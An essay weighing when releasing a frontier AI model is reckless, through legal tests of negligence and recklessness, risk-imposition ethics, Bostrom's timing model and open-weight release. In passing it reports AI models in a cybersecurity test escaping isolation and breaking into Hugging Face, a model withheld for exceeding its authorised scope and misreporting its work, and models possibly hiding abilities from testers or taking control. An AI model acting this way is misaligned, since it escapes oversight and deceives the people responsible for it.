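# When is releasing a frontier AI model reckless, and who should bear the cost?

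## What does it mean to call a release reckless?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, and each decides when to let other people use its own. A developer can release a model to a few vetted customers or to the general public. It can also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, after which anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall the copies. Before any release, the developer's own staff usually work with the model, a stage called internal deployment.

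Someone may use a frontier model to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, and the model may also do things nobody authorised. Much of the harm can fall on people who never used the model and had no say in its release, which is why critics often call a launch reckless. In conversation, the word may mean little more than "too early". The legal meaning is more exact, and it is useful because it divides the accusation into parts that a critic would have to prove and a developer could answer.

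### How a developer decides

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a recent example of the process. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. The company had tightened its requirements after July 2026, when models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

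日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) describes the post step by step. During research, OpenAI trains the model without an internet connection and monitors its output. Before staff may use the model in their daily work, the company tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Staff then use it with access to the internet, internal messages and source code, which OpenAI describes as a large change in the risk. Before a public launch, OpenAI runs more safety tests and automated attacks on the safeguards, and reviews the alerts from internal use again. Outside testers also examine the most capable models. OpenAI publishes the results in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, and limits some advanced cybersecurity and life-science abilities to users it has vetted. After launch, it keeps searching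 for misuse across accounts.

As it tests a model, the company compares the results with its safety framework, a published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or at least hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is rated "High" if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model is rated "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. For these models, OpenAI also promises safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

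These ratings affect which safeguards a model needs. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and that it needed stronger safeguards. However, Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the framework was being rewritten.

At OpenAI, executives and directors hold the formal power to stop a launch. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, can object and recommend safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. In 2024, OpenAI said that the committee and the full board could together delay a launch until safety concerns were resolved. It also said that one of the committee's early tasks was to review the launch criteria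 and safety results for a model called o1.

Developers sometimes withhold a model because of safety concerns. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. Jain also described a trade-off, since a model that keeps strictly within its permissions may give up too easily when a task becomes difficult.

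Outsiders have a growing role, but so far only as examiners. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that have agreed to examine models and safeguards inside OpenAI and report their findings.

### Negligence, recklessness and justified risk

All of these steps are precautions. The law starts from the principle that people must take precautions against foreseeably hurting others, which lawyers call a duty of care. Someone who fails to take reasonable care is negligent, even if they missed a danger they should have noticed. Recklessness is worse because the reckless person saw the danger and went ahead.

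*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán 2024), which OpenAI funded, uses a car to illustrate the difference between recklessness and negligence. Someone who drives knowing that the brakes are faulty is reckless, while someone who has never bothered to have them checked is negligent. The two cars may be equally dangerous to a pedestrian, so the difference lies in what the drivers know. The paper concludes that to avoid negligence, a developer must test an AI system extensively before deploying it.

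The standard American definition of recklessness comes from the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on. The Code defines a reckless person as one who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". This definition requires four things: the person was aware of the risk and disregarded it, the risk was substantial, it was unjustifiable, and disregarding it was a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation.

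To be reckless, a person must be aware of the risk but need not be certain that harm will follow. Someone who was certain would be guilty of something worse than recklessness.

The Code does not say how probable a harm must be for the risk to count as *substantial*. The Colorado Supreme Court faced the question in 2000, after a trained ski racer named Nathan Hall, going too fast to stop, hit and killed another skier. Lower courts had thrown out the charge of reckless manslaughter, reasoning that such skiing was not more likely than not to kill anyone. The Supreme Court reinstated it, holding that a risk well under 50% can be substantial, particularly when the possible harm is death. This matters for AI because hardly anyone claims that a given launch will *probably* cause a catastrophe.

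Taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustified. A surgeon who knowingly takes a substantial risk with a patient's life is not reckless if every alternative is worse. The benefits of an act, and the lack of a safer way to get them, can justify a risk that would otherwise be intolerable. Developers who describe themselves as pioneers are making this kind of argument. On the usual reading of the Code, the person must be aware of the risk, but the court judges whether it was justified, so a sincere belief that the project was worth the risk is no defence if it was not.

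Recklessness requires a *gross departure from reasonable conduct*, so ordinary misjudgement is not enough. The jury that eventually tried Hall convicted him of criminally negligent homicide, not reckless manslaughter, which shows how narrow the distinction can be even when nobody disputes what happened on the slope.

Most talk of reckless AI releases falls outside criminal law. In civil cases, recklessness can expose a defendant to punitive damages on top of compensation, and people also use the word as a moral judgement. The four parts are useful in all these settings, though a moral critic needs less proof than a prosecutor.

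### The arithmetic of reasonable care

How much care is reasonable? Judge Learned Hand proposed the best-known test in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone aboard. Hand reduced the problem to three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident without it (P) and the size of the loss if the accident happened (L). The owner owes the precaution when

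B < P × L.

Suppose a developer could run a further safety test and act on the result for $20 million, including the cost of delay, and that doing so would remove a 1% chance of an accident causing $5 billion in harm. The expected loss from that risk is 0.01 × $5 billion, or $50 million. This is more than the $20 million cost, so skipping the test is negligent. Strangers would suffer the harm, but under the formula the developer must count their loss as if it were its own.

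Real burdens can be large. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, and a delay also postpones whatever good the model would have done. A developer may fairly count such burdens on the B side.

The same comparison helps separate negligence from recklessness in civil law. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American accident law that courts often consult, a person is reckless if they know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to others in the same position, and fail to take a precaution whose burden is so small relative to the danger that the failure shows indifference. In the example above, a developer that knew the figures and skipped the $20 million test would certainly be negligent, but its lawyers could argue that it was not reckless, because the test cost two-fifths of the expected loss. That argument would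 be very weak if the test had cost $200,000.

Following industry custom is not a full defence either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that recur in developers' frameworks, such as conditions for halting development, set times for testing and some form of internal and external oversight. A developer that follows them can argue that it did what its industry normally does. But Hand rejected that defence in 1932, in a case about tugboats that sailed into a storm without working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but he held the owners liable because an entire trade can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

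### Where AI strains the definitions

The barge owner could look at how often barges broke loose, but nobody has a comparable record for a new frontier model, and the Hand formula is only as good as the probability put into it. In the worked example, the break-even probability is 0.4% ($20 million divided by $5 billion). A critic who puts the chance of the accident at 1% concludes that the developer owes the test, while an optimist who puts it at 0.1% calculates an expected loss of $5 million and concludes that it does not. If the possible loss is $200 billion, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm, the same test is worth running to remove a risk of only one in ten thousand. Probably nobody can currently tell a risk of that size from one ten times smaller.

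*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on the risks of frontier AI, and reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people might misuse their systems. A developer cannot assign a probability to a misuse it has never listed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases, the structured arguments that aviation and nuclear engineers use to show that a system is safe enough, as something to work towards. OpenAI admits that making them as rigorous for AI is difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Developers still have to estimate the risks, but with this much uncertainty, two careful people can apply Hand's test to the same launch and get opposite answers.

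Awareness is also hard to establish because the decision-maker is an organisation. An engineer may see an alarming test result, the advisory group may receive a summary of it, and the executives who approve the launch may hear only that the model passed. It is then unclear whether the company knew. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court allowed a jury to treat the combined knowledge of different employees as the bank's knowledge. Later courts have been cautious about this approach. For most serious offences, the Model Penal Code focuses instead on the board and senior managers. The choice between these approaches matters a great deal for a laboratory with hundreds of researchers and a short chain of approval. The way information moves inside the company matters too. If warnings never reach the people who can stop a launch, the company's precautions are defective,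 whatever those people believed. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, California's attorney general made an allegation about OpenAI's internal culture that no court had tested at the time.

Someone who sincerely believes that a launch carries no real risk is not consciously disregarding one, so under the Model Penal Code that person is at most negligent. English law adopted a wider test in the early 1980s, when the House of Lords decided in *R v Caldwell* that a person could be reckless for giving no thought to an obvious danger. The Lords abandoned that test in 2003, in the case of two boys aged 11 and 12 who had set fire to newspapers behind a shop, expecting the fire to burn itself out, and caused about £1 million of damage. The judges thought it unfair to punish people for risks they had not seen.

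Unlike the boys, a frontier developer has usually tested for the danger, named it and written a policy about it. It is more likely to argue that its safeguards had made the remaining risk negligible, and an English case from 1986 suggests how a court might receive that defence. A martial artist aimed a kick close to a shop window to show his friends that he could miss it, and broke the glass. He said he had weighed the odds and left what he thought was a sufficient margin. The court held that he was reckless because he had recognised a risk and believed only that he was keeping it small. A developer that rates its model as dangerous, adds safeguards and launches has likewise recognised a risk. But a model may do a great deal of good, whereas the kick had no purpose that could justify risking the window, so the argument becomes about whether the developer's risk was justified rather than whether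 it was aware of it. A separate question is whether the developer formed its confidence honestly or by avoiding the evidence against it.

Carelessness becomes recklessness when a developer knows of the danger, which gives developers an incentive not to test for it. A developer that looks hard for dangers and publishes them in a system card gives its critics evidence against it, while one that barely looks can plead ignorance. The law partly corrects for this by treating the failure to look as negligence and, often, by treating deliberate avoidance of the facts as equivalent to knowing them. Anyone judging a release needs to make the same correction to avoid judging the most candid developer most harshly.

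To judge a particular release, we therefore have to answer three questions. What did the people who could have stopped it know, and what would they have learned if they had looked? Was the risk worth imposing on those who would bear it, given the benefits and the safer ways of obtaining them? How careful was the developer, and which easy precautions did it skip? A developer can do well on one question and badly on another, for example by testing thoroughly and disclosing everything it finds, but still going ahead with a launch whose risk was not worth imposing.

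## How much risk may a developer impose on people who have not agreed to it?

A developer can know that a launch is dangerous and still be justified in going ahead, if it may fairly impose that risk on other people. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) uses a taxi ride to explore how much risk is fair to impose in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. A passenger is travelling with two close relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström assumes the passenger will refuse.

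Häggström, writing in August 2025, compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then about to release GPT-5. Both offer their customers something useful, but Häggström argues that in each case the worst outcome would do far more harm than the intended outcome would do good. In Altman's case, the worst outcome is that an advanced model could take control away from humans and possibly kill everyone.

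The two cases differ in some respects. The passenger knows the probability of a crash, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for a new model. A release also has much larger stakes on both sides, because GPT-5 might do a great deal of good and eight billion lives are at risk instead of four. The driver, unlike Altman, asks for permission. Häggström believes all these differences call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver.

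The comparison is less clear for the size of the stakes. The jump is a terrible bargain because, for someone with 40 years left to live, a 1% risk of death shortens life expectancy by about 146 days, and the passenger gains only five minutes. Raising the stakes on both sides doesn't show that a model release is an equally bad bargain. The same passenger might tell the driver to jump if one of the relatives was having a heart attack and the hospital was across the canal. Much of the argument about AI is over whether its benefits are minor, like the five minutes, or large enough to justify the risk, like reaching the hospital.

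### The Faust parameter

Some risk must be acceptable, even when the possible harm is human extinction. Häggström says he wouldn't object to a release with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, because he probably runs a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street. The limit therefore lies somewhere above 10⁻³⁰.

In February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* as the highest probability of an existential catastrophe they would accept in order for humanity to learn the answers to its greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest extinction risk a person would accept before they thought it right to halt AI development. Häggström also says that Aaronson hopes AI will protect humanity from other threats.

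Is 2% high? Häggström starts with a far smaller number. If a release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000.

He considers this a very large number of deaths for a single product. For any one person, though, the same release carries a one-in-a-million chance of death, roughly the risk of driving a few hundred miles. Both descriptions are accurate, but people who hear only the first are likely to judge the release differently from people who hear only the second.

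Häggström gives the 8,000 deaths serious weight but does not treat them as decisive. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it makes sense to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss, because the method can produce absurd results. If the calculation includes the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in future, a one-in-a-million risk means an expected loss of 10 billion lives. With the still larger estimates that assume space colonisation, even a 10⁻³⁰ risk can mean an expected loss of trillions of lives, which would rule out everyday acts such as crossing a street.

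His second calculation doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Suppose Altman accepts a 2% risk of human extinction for GPT-5. He would presumably accept it again for GPT-6, and other companies could claim the same allowance. If the risks are independent, the chance that humanity survives *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ. The chance of extinction reaches 18% after 10 releases and passes 50% after 35. To keep the total below 2% over 35 releases, each one could carry a risk of at most about 1 in 1,700.

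Independence is a strong assumption. If all the releases depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether a common training method produces trustworthy models, a world that survives the first release will probably survive the next few, and the total risk grows more slowly. It grows faster if each new model is more capable and dangerous than the last. In either case, a limit on the total risk from AI can't also serve as the limit for each release, and no single developer is entitled to use all of it.

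Häggström won't state his own Faust parameter, but he believes that the current risk is at least 10% and far above his parameter. Many researchers would dispute that estimate. He replies that developers should have to show that the risk is small before deployment. He adds that their tests can't show this, because no finite set of tests covers everything users will try, and a capable model might hide its abilities from the testers.

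### Why nobody can ask everyone

Surgeons need each patient's informed consent, but this requirement is hard to apply to developers. A patient who refuses an operation stops only their own, whereas a developer who releases a model to the world cannot exempt one objector from the risk that the model helps someone start a pandemic. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk whom Häggström cites, therefore sees a dilemma. If everyone has a veto, one person can block any project that affects many people, and most technological progress stops. If some people have no veto, they have no right to opt out, and Hansson thinks it is wrong to call this informed consent.

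Häggström accepts this and asks for collective approval instead. In his 2025 paper, he wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, he later asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He argues that even success would upend work and much of social life, so people are entitled to a say whether or not they fear extinction.

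No institution can hold such a vote, an American election would leave out most of the people at risk, and elections are too slow to rule on individual launches. Aaronson raises a different objection when he asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electricity or cars. Nobody did, but legislatures later imposed safety rules on electricity and cars, and a democratic limit on AI could work the same way. Voters would choose the people who set the limit, and developers would have to show that each model stayed within it.

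In a 2003 paper on the ethics of accepting risk, Hansson proposed a condition that does not require a vote. He started from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by other people. Under his condition, others may override this right only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving is the usual example, because each driver endangers the others but all of them gain from being allowed to drive.

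Hansson's condition is stricter than the Hand formula, which adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Suppose a launch is worth $1,000 to each of a million customers and costs each of a million other people $100 in expected losses from fraud and cyberattacks. The benefits are ten times the costs, but Hansson's condition still rules out the launch unless the second group also gets something from the system, such as compensation or better medicine. A developer could meet the condition for ordinary harms by sharing the gains. It is much harder to see how it could compensate people for a catastrophe that kills them, so their expected benefits would have to outweigh that risk in advance.

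William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He says the case for the benefits must be as rigorous as the case about the risks, it must count harm to the rest of society, and independent reviewers must check it. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harm aren't enough, but benefits ten times as large might be if the developer is confident that its estimates aren't wrong by a factor of ten.

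That last proviso is hard to meet, because an estimate of the risk of a rare catastrophe could quite plausibly be wrong by a factor of ten, which would use up the entire margin. Saunders therefore also ranks the kinds of evidence a developer might offer. A mathematical proof of safety ranks highest, but he considers it impossible for AI. Safety cases that scientists broadly accept rank lower, followed by extensive tests that try and fail to find dangerous abilities. If testers have found a dangerous behaviour and the developer has merely patched it, Saunders considers the evidence unacceptable where the risk is catastrophic, because a developer that doesn't understand the fault can't know how many similar ones remain. A general feeling that the model seems fine ranks lowest.

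Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Saunders thinks he could have accepted the test because the calculations had ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt, but he would probably have opposed it at a 1 in 1,000 risk of doom, a limit 20 times stricter than Aaronson's 2%. Häggström considers the test reckless in much the same way as today's launches, and quotes a report by the physicists that called for further work. But that report dates from 1946, so it is weak evidence of how sure they were before the test.

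Saunders adds that decision-makers should seek authority from the broadest and most legitimate source that circumstances allow. At a minimum, some decision-makers should have no money or power at stake. A developer could arrange this before its next launch, though it could not arrange a global referendum by then.

### What delay costs

Under all of these proposals, the developer must justify going ahead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that waiting needs justification too. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might learn to cure. Bostrom, who had spent much of his career warning about extinction, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will die fairly soon without it.

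His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 more years to live. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

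(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, told his newsletter's readers that Bostrom thinks superintelligence is worth pursuing despite a "non-zero" chance of extinction. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and his summary is a good deal milder than the calculation.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same inequality would give a limit of 33%. That is still very high, because the alternative to launching in the model is never launching, and most people would give up a lot to live longer.

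A developer's real choice is usually between now and later. Bostrom therefore adds safety work that gradually reduces the risk. From his formula for the best launch date, one can work out the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 in 40), m₁ is the rate after it (1 in 1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk of a failed launch. If that risk shrinks by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to roughly 19%. At that point, another year of safety work would save about 2 people in every 100 from a failed launch, but about 2 others who would have survived the launch would die while waiting. In this model, the best delay is a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50%, eight months if it starts at 20%, and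 zero if it starts at 5%.

Bostrom's death rate overstates the harm of waiting. A rate of 1 in 40 a year means 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, whereas the actual figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million a year. Bostrom's rate gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, when most people alive today will die decades from now. With the current death rate, the 19% limit drops to about 6%, though it would rise again as today's population aged. A 6% limit is still three times Aaronson's, so the correction weakens Bostrom's conclusion but does not refute it.

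The model also assumes that people can't get the long lives any other way. Bostrom acknowledges that if ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing dramatically, it might be best to wait 50 years. He also leaves out future generations, whose existence was central to his earlier work on extinction. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says other factors would matter to an overall judgement.

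An even more basic problem is that the model counts only expected years of life. In a footnote, Bostrom says the probability of doom can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that the launch kills. The model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to certainly killing 97% of people while the rest live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would think a developer entitled to make that trade. The heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, and Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom could fairly answer that calculating what people stand to gain does not settle who should decide.

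A strong reply to Häggström is that people who would die during a delay haven't agreed to it either. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch and the least time to wait. An argument for caution that considers only healthy people in rich countries overlooks them. The usual answer is that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Accident law makes a similar distinction, since the duty of care seldom includes a duty to rescue strangers. This supports putting a heavier burden on a developer that wants to launch, but the harm from delay still counts.

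The argument is also much stronger for superintelligence than for the next model in a product line. Holding back a model for two months delays a cure for ageing by two months only if all the later research slips as well. Bostrom himself recommends a pause before full deployment, lasting months or a few years in many of his scenarios, because he expects safety research to advance quickly once developers have a sufficiently advanced system to study. He summarises this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A developer could cite him in favour of fast research, but he offers little support for skipping the last round of tests.

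His warning about badly designed pauses is harder to dismiss. A pause that comes too early may discredit later ones, and a temporary ban may become permanent. Aaronson makes a similar point about nuclear power. He argues that the anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 1980s were certain they were protecting the future, but increased the world's dependence on fossil fuels by making reactors slow and expensive to build. Historians can dispute how much the activists contributed to this. Still, anyone who counts only the harms of a new technology will miss the harm from what people use instead.

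### Open models and doubts about the danger

Some critics of caution do not share Bostrom's hopes for superintelligence but argue that society suffers in more ordinary ways when developers keep their best models closed. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Ben Brooks (2025) objects to the emerging practice of publishing the weights of weaker models only. Brooks used to lead public policy at Stability AI, which publishes open models. He fears a "digital feudalism" in which businesses and public agencies rent an essential technology from a few companies and cannot inspect or change it.

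Outsiders who have a model's weights can look for hidden faults, adapt the model to a local language or a hospital, and run it without sending private data to the developer. Brooks counts about 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. He also argues that developers are only one line of defence. Banks can block fraudulent payments, and companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders.

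Brooks reverses Saunders's standard. He argues that powerful open models should be legal by default, and that governments should restrict them only if the evidence is reasonably certain, the risk is unacceptable, and no less burdensome precaution would deal with it. He notes that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 found wide disagreement about loss of control and no consensus on several other dangers. He would accept compulsory outside testing and a written justification for each release.

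Saunders and Brooks agree that the evidence is poor but disagree about who should lose when it is. Brooks's rule is sensible for modest, repairable harms, since governments that banned everything with an uncertain risk would ban most inventions. It is less convincing for irreparable harms. Part of his evidence is also out of date. In August 2025 he wrote that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but a year later OpenAI rated Astra as a critical cybersecurity risk.

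Others think the debate rests on an exaggerated danger. In September 2026, CBS News reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called warnings of human extinction "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump administration AI adviser, said that caution was warranted but that the warnings were "becoming a panic". He wanted AI companies to manage the safety risks themselves.

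Both men have business interests in AI, though this doesn't make them wrong. If the chance of extinction is closer to 10⁻³⁰ than to 2%, Häggström's calculations have no practical importance, and restrictions give up real benefits for nothing. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* makes the related argument that a possible link to extinction doesn't exempt AI from the methods people use to judge housing policy, medicine or war. But to show that a danger is overstated, a sceptic needs an estimate of it, or at least a reason to think it is tiny. The remarks by Huang and Sacks contain neither. They also don't address serious harms short of extinction, such as a model helping criminals break into hospitals. If companies are to manage the risks themselves, as Sacks proposes, the public needs to know what level of risk those companies consider acceptable.

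### Limits in numbers

Other dangerous industries state what level of risk is acceptable, and Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators usually have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

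Extinction would kill everyone, so a release with a 2% extinction risk would expose each person to a 1 in 50 chance of death. That is 200 times the annual risk that Britain allows a nuclear plant to impose on a person. A one-in-a-million extinction risk would just about meet the "broadly acceptable" standard for individual risk. But British regulators set separate, stricter limits for accidents that would kill 100 or more people, because a test of individual risk doesn't account for how many people die together.

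AI developers rarely set limits on the probability of harm. According to Ziosi and colleagues, they mostly use capability thresholds, such as the levels at which OpenAI rates a model "High" or "Critical". OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm in numbers but does not set an acceptable probability of causing it, and OpenAI itself judges when safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Some AI executives have estimated the overall danger, though. Häggström cites a 2023 interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the risk of catastrophe from the technology as a whole at 10% to 25%, which was a forecast rather than a limit for releasing a model.

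Developers can reasonably defend using capability thresholds because they can test whether a model finds software flaws, whereas a claim that it has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a disaster would be mostly guesswork without a record of past accidents. However, outsiders can't tell from a capability threshold how much danger remains after the safeguards, or whether one company tolerates ten times as much as another. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out the safety margin that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires to allow for faulty tests and for safeguards that people evade. Most developers also have no explicit method for adding up different risks, so a model could pass each test separately and still be too dangerous overall.

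Many developers assess marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. This is sensible when the baseline is information found in every library, but less reassuring when it is a competitor's latest model. If ten releases in a row each raise the danger by 10%, every developer can call its own contribution small, but the danger grows to about 2.6 times its original level.

It also matters who sets the limit. In American aviation, the regulator sets it, not the airlines. Saunders recalls that an early draft of OpenAI's framework didn't say whether the company would release a model it had rated "Critical". When he and others objected, he says, a senior executive asked whether they couldn't imagine wanting to deploy one. The company then promised to hold back such models unless it could reduce the risk, and Saunders gives it some credit for that. But by his account, a commitment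 that affects everyone depended on whether employees happened to speak up.

### Releases that a developer can take back

When nobody knows the probability of harm, being able to stop is valuable. A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can monitor how people use it, suspend an abusive customer or withdraw the model from everyone. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this with copies that others download, as Brooks concedes even though he supports open release.

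Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model has a hidden ability that would cause $100 million of damage a month. If the developer hosts the model and shuts off the ability after one month, the expected loss is 0.05 × $100 million, or $5 million. If the developer releases the weights and copies circulate for two years before defenders catch up, the expected loss is $120 million. The open release therefore needs 24 times as much benefit to justify it. A developer could defend it by showing that the benefits of openness are that large, or that banks, software companies and others would contain the damage much sooner.

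The ability to withdraw a model helps only if someone notices the problem and is willing to act, and a company may hesitate to switch off a product that thousands of businesses depend on. Withdrawal also doesn't help when the damage is done before anyone can respond, as with a stolen database, a released pathogen or a model that copies itself to computers beyond the developer's control. In these cases a hosted release can be as irreversible as an open one, and the developer has to rely on what it learned before the launch.

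Delaying a release is easier to reverse than publishing a model's weights, which a developer cannot take back. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it could still release the model later, although anyone the model would have helped in the meantime had to go without. A developer can likewise host a new model first and publish the weights after watching how people use it for some months. Brooks reports that OpenAI approved its open model GPT-OSS in 2025 partly because it was less capable than the company's closed models. He worries that open models will always trail behind, leaving users dependent on a few companies. That would be a real harm, but a developer that has waited too long can still publish the weights.

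## Whose attitude to risk should decide, the developer's or the public's?

Two people can agree on how likely each outcome of a launch is, and on how good or bad it would be, and still disagree about whether to go ahead. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of restaurant. Nate and Kate both rate a fashionable restaurant more than twice as highly as a mediocre one, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. Nate goes there and hopes for a table, while Kate books the mediocre one, which takes reservations. They differ only in their risk attitude, which is how much weight a person gives to bad outcomes compared with good ones of the same probability and size.

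### Two ways to value a gamble

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose everyone agrees that a release has a 95% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 5% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, and that holding the model back is worth zero. The expected utility of the release is

0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = +45,

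so the developer should release.

The theory can explain some cautious choices. Johanna Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, gives the example of someone who prefers a certain £100 to a 50% chance of £300. The first £100 may be more useful to that person than the next £200. In the launch example, however, the numbers already measure value, so anyone who still wants to give the bad outcome extra weight needs a different theory.

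The philosopher Lara Buchak defended one in 2013, called risk-weighted expected utility. Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out the formula. For two outcomes, it starts from the worse one and adds the possible gain over it, adjusted for the person's risk attitude:

value = worst + r(p) × (best − worst).

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and r is a function that describes the person's attitude. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A risk-avoidant person might have r(p) = p², which makes the release worth

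−1,000 + 0.95² × 1,100 = −7.25,

so the developer should hold back. Squaring the probability amounts to imagining that the gamble runs twice and only the worse result counts.

Many people make choices that expected utility can't explain. In a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both cases, the bolder option raises the chance of winning nothing by one percentage point, in return for a 10% chance of winning $5 million instead of $1 million. Expected utility requires people to be bold both times or cautious both times, whereas Buchak's formula allows the usual answers. Defenders of expected utility can reply that people who give those answers are making a mistake or also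 care about avoiding regret.

Differences in attitude to risk probably explain less of the disagreement about AI than they seem to. In the launch example, expected utility favours release at any risk of harm below about 9.1%. Squaring the probability of a good outcome lowers that limit to about 4.7%, because for small risks it roughly doubles the weight of the bad outcome. Estimates of the danger from AI differ by far more than a factor of two, so people who seem to disagree about how much risk to accept may instead disagree about how likely harm is.

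### Choosing for someone else

Buchak thinks a wide range of attitudes to risk is rational when people choose for themselves. But under her Risk Principle, when they choose for someone else, they should use the other person's attitude if they know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason.

She gives the example of a carpool driver who discovers that the back seatbelts don't work. The driver needs the passengers' permission before taking them in the car, but doesn't need permission to fix the belts first and arrive late. This holds even if all the passengers would have preferred to travel with broken belts. On this view, a developer that tolerates a lot of risk may not assume that everyone else does.

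The principle requires caution, but the words "within reason" mean that the most anxious person doesn't get a veto. Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. If r is a power of p, as in p², that attitude lowers the acceptable risk in the launch example to about 3.6%. A launch with a 1% chance of the same harm would still score about +72, so it would be acceptable.

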